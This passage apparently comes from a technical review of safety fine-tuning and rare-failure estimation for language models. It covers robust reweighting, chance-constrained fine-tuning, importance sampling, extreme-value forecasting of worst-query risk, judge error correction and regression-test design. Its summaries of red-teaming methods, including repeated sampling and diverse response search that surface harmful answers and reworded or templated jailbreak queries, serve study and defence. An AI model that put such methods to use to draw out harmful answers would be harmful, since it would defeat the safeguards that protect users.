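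Suppose the data have 10,000 dimensions and the true mean is at zero. The clean points, 90% of the data, follow a standard normal distribution, so nearly all of them are about 100 units from zero, scattered in every direction. The other 10% are wrong and all sit at a single point, also 100 units from zero. The mean of all the data is 10 units from zero, toward the wrong point. The wrong points are 90 units from that mean and the clean points about 100.5, so when DORO drops the 10% of points with the highest losses, it drops only clean ones. The wrong points now make up 11% of the remaining data, and the estimate moves to about 11 units from zero.

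This case is artificial, but errors that resemble one another can pull other models toward them too, as the invented dates in the Cochrane summaries may have done.

Li and colleagues offer a different method with a proof that covers the algorithm itself. The proof applies only to linear models with certain convex losses, so it doesn't extend to language models.

### When extra weight changes nothing

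Reweighting can also fail because it has no lasting effect. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, studied models with more parameters than training examples. Such a model can often fit every example exactly, and an exact fit stays exact however the examples are weighted.

For a linear model with squared loss, every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one solution reachable through such updates fits all the data. Ordinary and reweighted training therefore end at the same model, provided that each example's weight converges to a positive value. Zhai demonstrated this with six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The model converged to the same parameters under ordinary training, fixed weights that favored the rare digit, and group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the higher loss.

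He proved a similar result for very wide neural networks. Weight penalties help only if they are strong enough to keep the model from fitting the training data closely. Stopping training early or changing the data can also help.

The proof doesn't directly cover CVaR, which gives most examples zero weight at any moment. It also may not apply to safety fine-tuning that ends after a few passes, before the model has fitted all the examples. But a developer who trains for a long time should check that giving rare refusals more weight changed the model's behavior on new prompts, not just the order in which it learned the examples.

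### Risk-averse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, CVaR applies to the rewards of the model's own answers. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) used it to train GPT-2 and GPT-J, two small and now very old models, to finish a film review positively and to continue online text without toxicity.

In the basic method, an answer affects the update only if its reward is at or below a cut-off q, the reward that marks the worst fraction α of the batch:

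weight of an answer = (reward − q) / (α × number of answers)

Answers below the cut-off have a negative weight, so training makes these worst answers less likely. With 100 answers and α = 5%, at most five affect the update, and the one exactly at the cut-off has a weight of zero. Much of the computation spent generating answers is therefore wasted.

A model trained only on its failures also has little chance to learn what good answers look like. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore started from models already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. They first trained on every answer in the batch, then gradually narrowed training to the worst ones.

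They report that the risk-averse models beat ordinary RL on the most negative or toxic prompts and also did better over all prompts. So protecting the tail did not cost anything on average in these tasks. The paper illustrates the difference with sample completions of difficult prompts, where a higher score is better:

| Prompt | Score of the prompt | After ordinary RL | After risk-averse RL |
|---|---|---|---|
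| Film review 1 | −2.99 | −1.50 | +0.69 |
| Film review 2 | −2.92 | −2.84 | +0.29 |
| Online comment 1 | −3.60 | −3.47 | +0.49 |
| Online comment 2 | −2.57 | −2.49 | +1.36 |

These examples are hand-picked, and they show a weakness in the score. The first review calls the film awful and the plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which scores high for sentiment but makes no sense as a review. Neither task tests whether a model refuses a harmful request.

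Taking the worst answers across a whole batch mainly targets the input tail. Suppose a batch has ten answers to each of ten prompts, and the ten worst answers are all to one difficult prompt. With α = 10%, training would use only the answers to that prompt. The method in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* instead uses the worst answers to a single prompt, which targets the output tail. Like GRPO, it can learn only from failures that appear in the sampled answers.

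### Limiting the share of safety examples that get worse

A developer can also keep the main objective unchanged and add a limit on how much safety may decline. This limit usually applies to the average decline, but Entesari and Fazlyab propose a chance constraint, which limits the share of safety examples that get noticeably worse.

Each example's decline, Δ, is the increase in the loss on its safe reference answer since the start of fine-tuning. If Δ is 1.1, the model is about a third as likely to give that answer as it was at the start, because e^(−1.1) is about 0.33.

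They prove that an average limit is not enough by constructing a counterexample. Let μ be the limit on the mean decline and τ a larger decline that the developer considers unacceptable. For any share α smaller than μ/τ, if that share of examples declines by slightly more than τ and the rest don't change, the mean decline is slightly more than α × τ, which can still be below μ. With μ = 0.1 and τ = 1, 9% of the examples could decline by 1.1 each, for a mean of 0.099.

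Limiting the average decline to μ provides some protection if no example improves, because the share of examples that decline by more than τ then can't exceed μ/τ. The limit provides much less protection when some examples improve, because their gains offset the declines. If the log-probability of the safe answer rises by 0.5 on 90% of examples and falls by 4 on the other 10%, it rises by 0.05 on average, but the model becomes about 55 times less likely to give the safe answer on those 10%.

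The chance constraint is:

share of safety examples with Δ > τ ≤ α

A count jumps from one value to the next and so has no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smooth or sloping function that is never smaller than the count. One option is an exponential, which turns the constraint into a limit on the tilted loss with a positive tilt, applied to Δ. In their experiments, they used a ramp:

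mean of max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0) ≤ α

Their main settings were τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. With those numbers, the expression inside the maximum simplifies to 10Δ, so the constraint becomes:

mean of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005

This still limits an average, but more strictly than usual, because examples that improve can't offset those that decline. It guarantees that no more than 5% of the examples decline by over 0.1. But with these settings, the correction gives every example that has declined the same weight, no matter how large the decline.

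Training could still badly weaken a very rare kind of refusal. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the safety data and nothing else declines, the log-probability of the safe answer could fall by 5 on each of its examples, making that answer about 150 times less likely. The exact chance constraint would allow even larger declines, since up to 5% of the examples could decline without limit.

### How the correction changes each update

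Before each update, the method checks whether the step would break the constraint. Let L be the loss on the new task and g the left side of the ramp constraint minus α, so that g is positive when the model is over the limit. The direction of the update is:

direction = −∇L − λ∇g

λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / |∇g|²)

When the ordinary step is acceptable, λ is zero and the step stays the same. When the model is exactly at the limit, the correction removes the part of the step that would raise g and keeps the rest. For example, if the ordinary step is (3, 1) and g rises only in the first direction, the corrected step is (0, 1).

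The constant κ controls how much of the remaining room below the limit a single step may use. Entesari and Fazlyab set it to the inverse of the learning rate, which lets a step use all of that room. If the model is already over the limit, the step must be one that a linear approximation predicts will bring it back within the limit.

The guarantee assumes exact gradients, but the experiments estimated them from ten safety examples at a time. A kind of refusal that makes up 1% of the safety data would be missing from about 90% of those batches. The extra calculation also roughly doubled the time per step, from 137 to 282 milliseconds on the 4-billion-parameter model.

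### Tests on three models

Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned each of the three models they had aligned on 5,000 safe answers on 1,000 new examples, half from a new task and half harmful questions with harmful answers. The tasks were SST-2 (judging the sentiment of film-review sentences), AG News (sorting news by topic) and GSM8K. They measured harm on the same 700 prompts as before, counting an answer as harmful if its classifier score exceeded 0.4.

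The detailed results for Qwen-3.5-4B show how alignment and later training on SST-2 affected different parts of the distribution:

| Percentile of harm score | Before alignment | After alignment | Then SST-2, no defense | Then SST-2, chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.248 | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.151 |
| 50th | 0.365 | 0.296 | 0.446 | 0.272 |
| 75th | 0.531 | 0.504 | 0.705 | 0.494 |
| 90th | 0.707 | 0.738 | 0.890 | 0.726 |
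| 95th | 0.824 | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.827 |
| 99th | 0.938 | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.947 |

Alignment lowered the harmful share and the scores up to the 75th percentile, but raised the scores at the 90th percentile and above. But the evidence that the tail got worse is weak. The paper reports only one alignment run, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between random seeds. With 700 prompts, the sampling error in each 90th percentile is probably about 0.02, so chance could explain a rise of 0.03.

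The score is also a classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer is harmful, and doesn't measure how much damage the answer would do. The small rise in the 90th percentile therefore means only that the classifier was slightly more certain that answers were harmful.

For Qwen-3.5-9B, the paper reports averages over three fine-tuning runs. Vaccine, one of the rival defenses, changes the alignment stage to make the model less sensitive to later training. SafeLoRA adjusts the finished model by moving the weight changes from fine-tuning toward directions associated with safety.

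| Method | SST-2: harmful share | SST-2: 90th percentile | GSM8K: harmful share | GSM8K: 90th percentile | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, before the task | 54.6% | 0.781 | 54.6% | 0.781 | 25.0% |
| No defense | 67.0% | 0.898 | 68.1% | 0.947 | 30.0% |
| Vaccine | 60.1% | 0.938 | 68.7% | 0.947 | 22.7% |
| SafeLoRA | 53.1% | 0.771 | 50.1% | 0.760 | 25.8% |
| Chance constraint | 53.9% | 0.836 | 54.8% | 0.857 | 32.5% |

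Vaccine lowered the harmful share on SST-2 by 7 points but raised the 90th percentile from 0.898 to 0.938. On AG News, the share fell from 67.2% to 62.2% while the percentile rose from 0.885 to 0.938. That rise is large compared with the variation between runs, so it is better evidence than the alignment result. However, Vaccine's alignment stage lasted 20 passes through the data instead of three, so the longer training may be partly responsible.

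The chance constraint shows a milder version of the pattern. After training on SST-2, the harmful share was slightly below the aligned model's, but the 90th percentile was 0.055 higher. The paper concludes that the method leaves the aligned model's safety essentially intact. That is true of the harmful share but doubtful for this model's tail.

The method also never had the lowest percentile score across the three models and three tasks. SafeLoRA had the lowest 90th percentile in all six Qwen comparisons, although it was not designed to control the tail. For Llama, the paper compares medians because the higher percentiles were close to 1 for every defense, so we can learn little about the worst cases from those results.

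The better argument for the chance constraint is that it let the models learn more while limiting harm. On GSM8K, Qwen-3.5-4B reached 26.7% accuracy with the constraint and 13.5% with SafeLoRA, at almost the same harmful share. But it reached 63.3% with no defense, so the constraint lowered accuracy by 36.6 points. On SST-2, the constraint lowered the same model's accuracy by less than 2 points.

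Stricter settings might protect the tail better. In single runs on Qwen-3.5-4B and SST-2, two variants, one with τ = 0 and the other with β = 1, had the lowest 90th percentile, 0.676, compared with 0.707 for the main settings. In both, the ramp formula is satisfied only if the model becomes more likely to give the safe answers than it was before fine-tuning. Accuracy was about the same as with the main settings.

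A harder test started with models that a defense called Antibody had made safer. After Antibody's alignment stage, Qwen-3.5-4B had a harmful share of 20.4%. Fine-tuning on SST-2 raised the share to 37.8% with the chance constraint and to 27.3% with Antibody's own fine-tuning method. The constraint did better on GSM8K, where the share was 34.7% compared with 51.9% for Antibody's method, but that was still far above the original 20.4%.

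Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the loss on the safety examples doesn't capture all of the improvement in safety. The constraint measures whether the model still assigns high probability to a fixed set of safe answers, whereas the test measures the safety of what the model writes in response to new prompts. They propose applying the constraint to the model's own answers, scored by a reward model. This would tie training more closely to what the model actually writes, though sampling could still miss rare failures.

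The experiments also don't test the same gradient correction with a limit on the ordinary average, which is the comparison that would best support the paper's main argument. The benefit could therefore come from correcting each update rather than from limiting the share of examples that get worse.

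## Estimating rare failure rates

A model that passes every trial in a safety test may still fail often enough to matter. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, and the value of p that makes this chance 5% is an upper bound on the failure rate:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. Kaur (2026) uses this rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to work out what common safety benchmarks can establish. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score gives a bound of only 0.57%.

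The table gives the chance that a model gets through a test with no failures:

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 3,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 74% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

Trials are often not independent, because many benchmarks contain several versions of the same prompt. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard approximation:

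effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of versions of each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between their results. If m is 25 and ρ is 0.1, 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.34%.

The bound also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. If ten of the 3,000 prompts are in a rare encoding and the model passes all ten, the bound on its failure rate for encoded prompts is 26%. If the test includes no encoded prompts, it gives no bound for them.

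Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, a red team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team tries once and fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a model failure to provide equally strong evidence that the model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The red team's success rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones on models already known to be safe or unsafe. A team that breaks nearly every model, safe or unsafe, provides little evidence when it fails.

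### Rare failures at scale

If a model receives a million queries and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is one. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A test of 3,000 such queries would reveal a failure only about 0.3% of the time. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behavior nobody saw during development can become common once a model is in wide use.

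### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues tested how many failures a single answer misses. They took 313 harmful queries from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, without adding any jailbreak, and collected two sets of answers from each model. One set had a single greedy answer per query, for which the model always chose the most probable next token. The other had 10,000 randomly sampled answers per query. The table shows the share of queries that drew at least one answer a judge model rated harmful:

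| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe from their greedy answers, and so did Phi-4, more or less. Repeated sampling separated all three.

The right-hand column counts a query the same whether one answer was harmful or 5,000 were, so it doesn't measure how often the models gave harmful answers. A query whose answers each have a 0.01% chance of being harmful has a 63% chance of being counted.

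The judge may also have wrongly flagged some safe answers as harmful. A judge that makes this mistake on one safe answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of making it at least once in a set of 10,000. However, if the judge made such errors equally often for every model, they could account for at most 17.9% of queries, the total share flagged for Olmo-3-7B. Most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B is therefore probably real.

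### Importance sampling

The experiment needed more than three million answers per model, which is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample answers from a less safe "proposal" model and correct for the difference between the two models:

estimated harm probability = mean of [ (probability under target model / probability under proposal model) × h ]

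The mean is over the sampled answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. The target is the model under test. The proposal is a copy of the target, altered to refuse less often but otherwise stay as similar as possible.

Suppose the target gives a harmful answer to some query 0.01% of the time, and the proposal gives the same harmful answers 10% of the time. Each harmful answer is then 1,000 times as likely under the proposal, so it gets a weight of 0.001. Among 1,000 answers from the proposal, about 100 will be harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, which is 0.01%. If the developer instead sampled 1,000 answers from the target, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

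Real savings are smaller than in this example because the weights vary from answer to answer. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.01%. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, though they tested only 20 queries for each.

If the target model can write a kind of harmful answer that the proposal model almost never writes, the samples will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. A much less safe proposal model produces more harmful answers, but it also differs more from the target, so a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often don't have.

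The lowest estimates are the hardest to check. If 10 of 10,000 ordinarily sampled answers are harmful, the measured rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. When Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with ordinary sampling, they left out any query for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer. Some of their estimates, including one of about five in a trillion for Phi-4, are far too low for this comparison to confirm.

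Importance sampling can also estimate how often rare prompts trigger a particular output, but the search for such prompts may fail. Parulekar and Liu studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). For the rarest outputs, the search often found no triggering prompt, so the estimate was zero, which a developer could wrongly find reassuring.

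Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier steps. If six steps each have a 10% chance, the whole chain has a one in a million chance. Their method was generally less biased than the best earlier method, which tended to overestimate. But the earlier method did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as a developer worried about catastrophic failures might want. The experiments used models with only one to four layers and predicted a single token, so they are very different from a test of harmful answers.

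### Diverse response sampling

A developer who only needs examples of harmful answers, not their probability, can search for them with less computation. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) start with 1,024 short partial answers to the same prompt. They keep a smaller set of fairly probable partial answers that differ in meaning, extend those, and repeat until they have 16 or 64 full answers. This avoids generating hundreds of nearly identical refusals in full.

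They tested four models on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. An attack succeeded if any answer to the prompt was harmful:

| Method | Success with 16 answers | Success with 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 45% | 70% |
| Diverse beam search (an older method) | 43% | 61% |
| Hajra and colleagues' method | 83% | 96% |

With 64 answers, the paper's method reached at least 97% of the success rate of 1,024 independent answers on every model and benchmark tested. According to the paper, this took 8% to 29% of the computation needed for all 1,024.

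These success rates can't be converted into probabilities of harm because the selection step favors unusual answers. If 8 of the 64 answers are harmful, the chance of a harmful answer in ordinary use could still be far below one in eight. The answers are more useful as training material. After safety training on harmful answers from this method, attack success was 24%, compared with 36% for answers from independent sampling and 41% for answers from diverse beam search.

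### Forecasting the worst query

An accurate estimate for one query is a poor guide to other queries, even ones with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm probability was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewrite. A developer therefore also needs to estimate the risk from queries that nobody has tested.

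Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the harm probability of each tested query and forecast two quantities for a larger set of n queries:

worst-query risk = highest harm probability among the n queries

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Worst-query risk is the highest chance of a harmful answer to any single query, while aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once. The two can be very different. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is 0.0001% and the aggregate risk is 63%. But if one query has a 50% chance and the rest have none, both risks are 50%.

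To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each harm probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a line. For many distributions, the highest values approach a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is nearly straight on this kind of plot.

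In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores cover the range from about one query in 100 to one in 1,000. Suppose the fitted line rises by 0.4 each time queries become ten times rarer:

| Share of queries with a higher score | Score | Harm probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.6 | 0.00014% | Evaluation |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.2 | 0.012% | Evaluation |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.8 | 0.24% | Forecast |
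| 1 in 100,000 | −1.4 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The developer has not seen a query with a harm probability much above 0.012%, but can expect one near 1.7% among 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models that are now old, using requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

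The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three powers of ten on average.

Underestimates are the more dangerous error, since they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method also had a larger average error, 2.4 powers of ten. This is good evidence for using only the highest scores, because typical queries are a poor guide to the worst one.

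Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but excludes every other wording. In a smaller test with sampled answers, Jones and colleagues looked at cases where the highest harm probability was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in the larger set. The forecast correctly predicted a value above 50% in 75% of these cases.

### When the tail changes shape

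The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the evaluation set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes what happens when it doesn't. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line as queries become rarer, and too high if they level off.

A rare kind of query can cause a much larger error. In the example above, suppose one query in 10,000 uses an encoding that gives it a 50% probability of harm. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, so the line would describe only the other queries. The developer would still forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7% for 100,000 queries, but about ten of those queries would have a 50% probability of harm.

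Real prompts can produce errors of this kind. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues' 34% may therefore be too optimistic for more varied prompts, because all their queries about each substance came from a single set of instructions.

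The forecast also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be very similar by standard measures and still have very different extremes if the deployment is large enough. Attackers make this worse by searching for queries that cause failures.

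A change in training can also alter the rate of rare failures, so an earlier forecast may no longer apply. A new forecast would help only if the evaluation included enough of the affected requests.

### Training for a forecastable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast is more accurate. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the deployment's highest scores from the evaluation set and use the forecast error as the training loss.

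A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk score.

The first test of the training used a game in which a small model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so small evaluation sets usually had none. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that simply lowered the risk. Both methods made the worst leak far less likely. In a second test, where an agent had to avoid traps in a grid, the two methods improved the forecast about equally.

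On the toxic WildChat prompts, an early attempt ruined the model's replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal, cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The training pool contained the same kinds of rare prompt as the test, which is a serious limitation. Someone who already has examples of a rare failure can train the model to avoid it or test for it directly. The results don't show that the method makes unknown kinds of failure easier to forecast.

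### Judge errors

All of these estimates depend on a judge to decide which answers are harmful. When failures are rare, most of the answers it flags can be safe. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.01%, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 0.1% of safe answers. Among a million answers, it would flag all 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 safe ones. About 9% of the flagged answers would be real failures, and the measured failure rate would be 0.11%, eleven times the true rate.

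Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts that break the site's rules. Their formula for the measured rate is:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Recall is the share of real failures that the judge catches. Solving for the true rate gives a standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

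true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate the judge's error rates for this correction from a set of labelled examples. When failures are very rare, though, these estimates have to be extremely precise. With a measured rate of 0.11% and perfect recall, the corrected rate is 0.01% if the false-alarm rate is 0.10%, but 0.02% if it is 0.09% and zero if it is 0.11%. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check roughly 380,000 safe answers. Reading the 1,100 flagged answers and counting the real failures would take much less work.

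False alarms can distort importance sampling estimates especially badly. In the earlier example, each harmful answer had a weight of 0.001, but ordinary refusals would have an average weight of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal among the 1,000 answers, the estimate would rise from 0.01% to about 0.12%. Someone should therefore check the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

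Reading flagged answers doesn't reveal the failures that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught only about 20% of known failure patterns. If a judge like this flags nothing in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.5%, five times as high as with a perfect judge. Even calculating that bound requires human labels to establish what share of failures the judge catches. Harmful answers found through a proposal model or diverse sampling could help measure that share, but the judge may do worse on kinds of harm that those methods didn't find.

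## Testing whether a training change made rare or adversarial cases worse

A developer can't tell from one model's failure rate whether a training change, such as a filter or a new loss function, caused the failures. They have to compare models that differ only in that change.

### Three versions of the training data

The developer trains one model on all the data, another on the filtered data, and a third on data with the same number of examples deleted at random. The third model is needed because filtering changes both which examples remain and how many. If the filtered model does worse on rare prompts than the all-data model but no worse than the random-deletion model, the smaller data set explains the drop. If it does worse than both, the filter's choice of examples caused the drop.

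A stricter control randomly deletes the same proportion of examples from each language or source as the filter did. This shows whether the filter's choice of individual examples mattered, or only the change in the mix of languages and sources.

Methods that reweight examples need a different control. For loss truncation, the control ignores the same number of examples in each batch but picks them at random. For a robust loss, the developer can record the factor by which it scales down each example, then shuffle those factors among the examples.

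Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose the failure rate on rare prompts has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs of the same version. With three runs per version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two versions is about ±7 points. With ten runs, it is about ±3. Adding test prompts can't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from differences between training runs.

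All the models should answer the same prompts, with the same judge, sampling settings and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). A different system prompt can change which model appears safer. In tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. On the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5.1 did better, with 99.53% compared with 98.54% for Opus 5.

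### Testing on the examples that the filter removed

An ordinary test set may contain few prompts of the kinds that a filter deletes, so the deleted examples are a better source of test prompts. Before training, the developer sets some of them aside at random and keeps them out of all three versions. Otherwise the all-data model would be tested on prompts it had trained on, and could do well by memorizing them.

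People then check the labels by hand, because a model that fails to reproduce a wrong label may be right. The reviewers should know the language or subject. They should see removed and kept examples mixed together, without knowing which are which, so that the filter's output doesn't influence their judgment. The valid examples become the test set.

This doesn't work for a kind of example that appears only once in the data. If that example goes into the test set, none of the three models can learn from it, so the test can't detect the harm from removing it. The developer should leave the example in the data and have someone write a new prompt of the same kind for the test.

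A test built from one model's failures also tends to favor other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for several models on jailbreak prompts that attacker models had designed to work on earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI notes that the lower refusal rates of two earlier models were therefore expected. The three-way comparison mostly avoids this problem if none of the tested models scored the data for filtering.

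### What to report beside the average

The developer should report how much the harm probability changed for each prompt, since large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. This requires several answers per prompt from each model. If each model answered only once, a prompt with a 50% harm probability in both models would get different verdicts half the time.

The 90th and 99th percentiles of these probabilities should also have confidence intervals, because with 500 prompts the 99th percentile depends on roughly the five worst.

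Breaking results down by harm type, language and prompt style can show where a change came from. In Anthropic's comparison without a system prompt, most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the responses it counted as harmful discouraged drug use.

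*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had gone through RL for safety and found that the effects varied by type of harm. The safety-trained version was somewhat more resistant overall to an attack that places requests in stock templates. But when the requests involved cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack succeeded more often on the safety-trained version than on the original for a given amount of computation. The benchmark has only 200 requests in six categories, so the results for individual categories are less certain than the overall result.

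Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety data covered some harm types much better than others. They did not test this explanation, but the three-way comparison could test it if a filter had removed mostly cybercrime examples.

Every safety result should include a measure of over-refusal. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, for example, attack success fell sharply when the models began refusing most harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

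### Paired tests and limits on harm

Since both models answer the same prompts, the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose each model answers 1,000 prompts once, and the old model fails on 40 while the new one fails on 30. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which exactly one model failed:

z = (failures only by the new model − failures only by the old model) / √(failures by exactly one model)

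If five prompts defeated both models, 25 defeated only the new one, and 35 defeated only the old one, then z is −10/√60, or −1.3, which could easily be chance. If the new model's 30 failures were all among the old model's 40, z would be −10/√10, or −3.2, which is strong evidence of improvement. The failure rates are the same in both cases, so comparing only the rates would miss this difference.

When each prompt has many answers, the developer can calculate the change in failure rate for each prompt and test the average change. The sample size is then the number of prompts, not the number of answers. Rewordings of one prompt should count as a single group.

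A model may be less safe after a training change even if a test finds no significant difference. OpenAI describes a decline on hateful image requests as not statistically significant, but a small test can miss a real decline. A non-inferiority test is better suited to this question because the developer decides in advance how much worsening is acceptable, and approves the change only if the upper confidence limit on the worsening is below that amount.

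Suppose the old model fails on 10 of 200 rare prompts and the new one fails on 14. The rise of 2 percentage points is not statistically significant, but the upper limit on the true rise is about 6 points (with 95% confidence, treating the samples as unpaired). If the developer had decided to accept a rise of at most 3 points, the new model would fail the test. Even if both models' true failure rates were 5%, the test would need about 650 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of approving the change.

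Testing many subgroups creates false alarms. Anthropic's harmful requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. If nothing had changed and the developer tested each combination at the 5% level, about six would appear worse by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.045% here. This keeps false alarms rare but would miss many real regressions in small groups. A better approach for safety testing is to screen at the 5% threshold first, then retest the flagged groups on new prompts. About 0.3 false alarms would remain after the retest, on average.

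Non-inferiority tests don't need this correction if the developer requires the model to pass in every group. A model that is too unsafe in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, so its chance of passing every test is no higher. However, a safe model would often fail at least one of 112 tests. The developer may need to choose a few important groups in advance and test those with more prompts.

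### How many answers a comparison needs

To detect a rise in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂ in unpaired samples, the standard formula is:

answers per model = 7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a doubling of the failure rate, the formula gives:

| Failure rate before | After | Answers per model |
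|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 235,000 |

At the lowest rates, the developer would expect about 24 failures from one model and 47 from the other. Collecting 235,000 answers per model, with five training runs for each of three versions, would require about 3.5 million in total.

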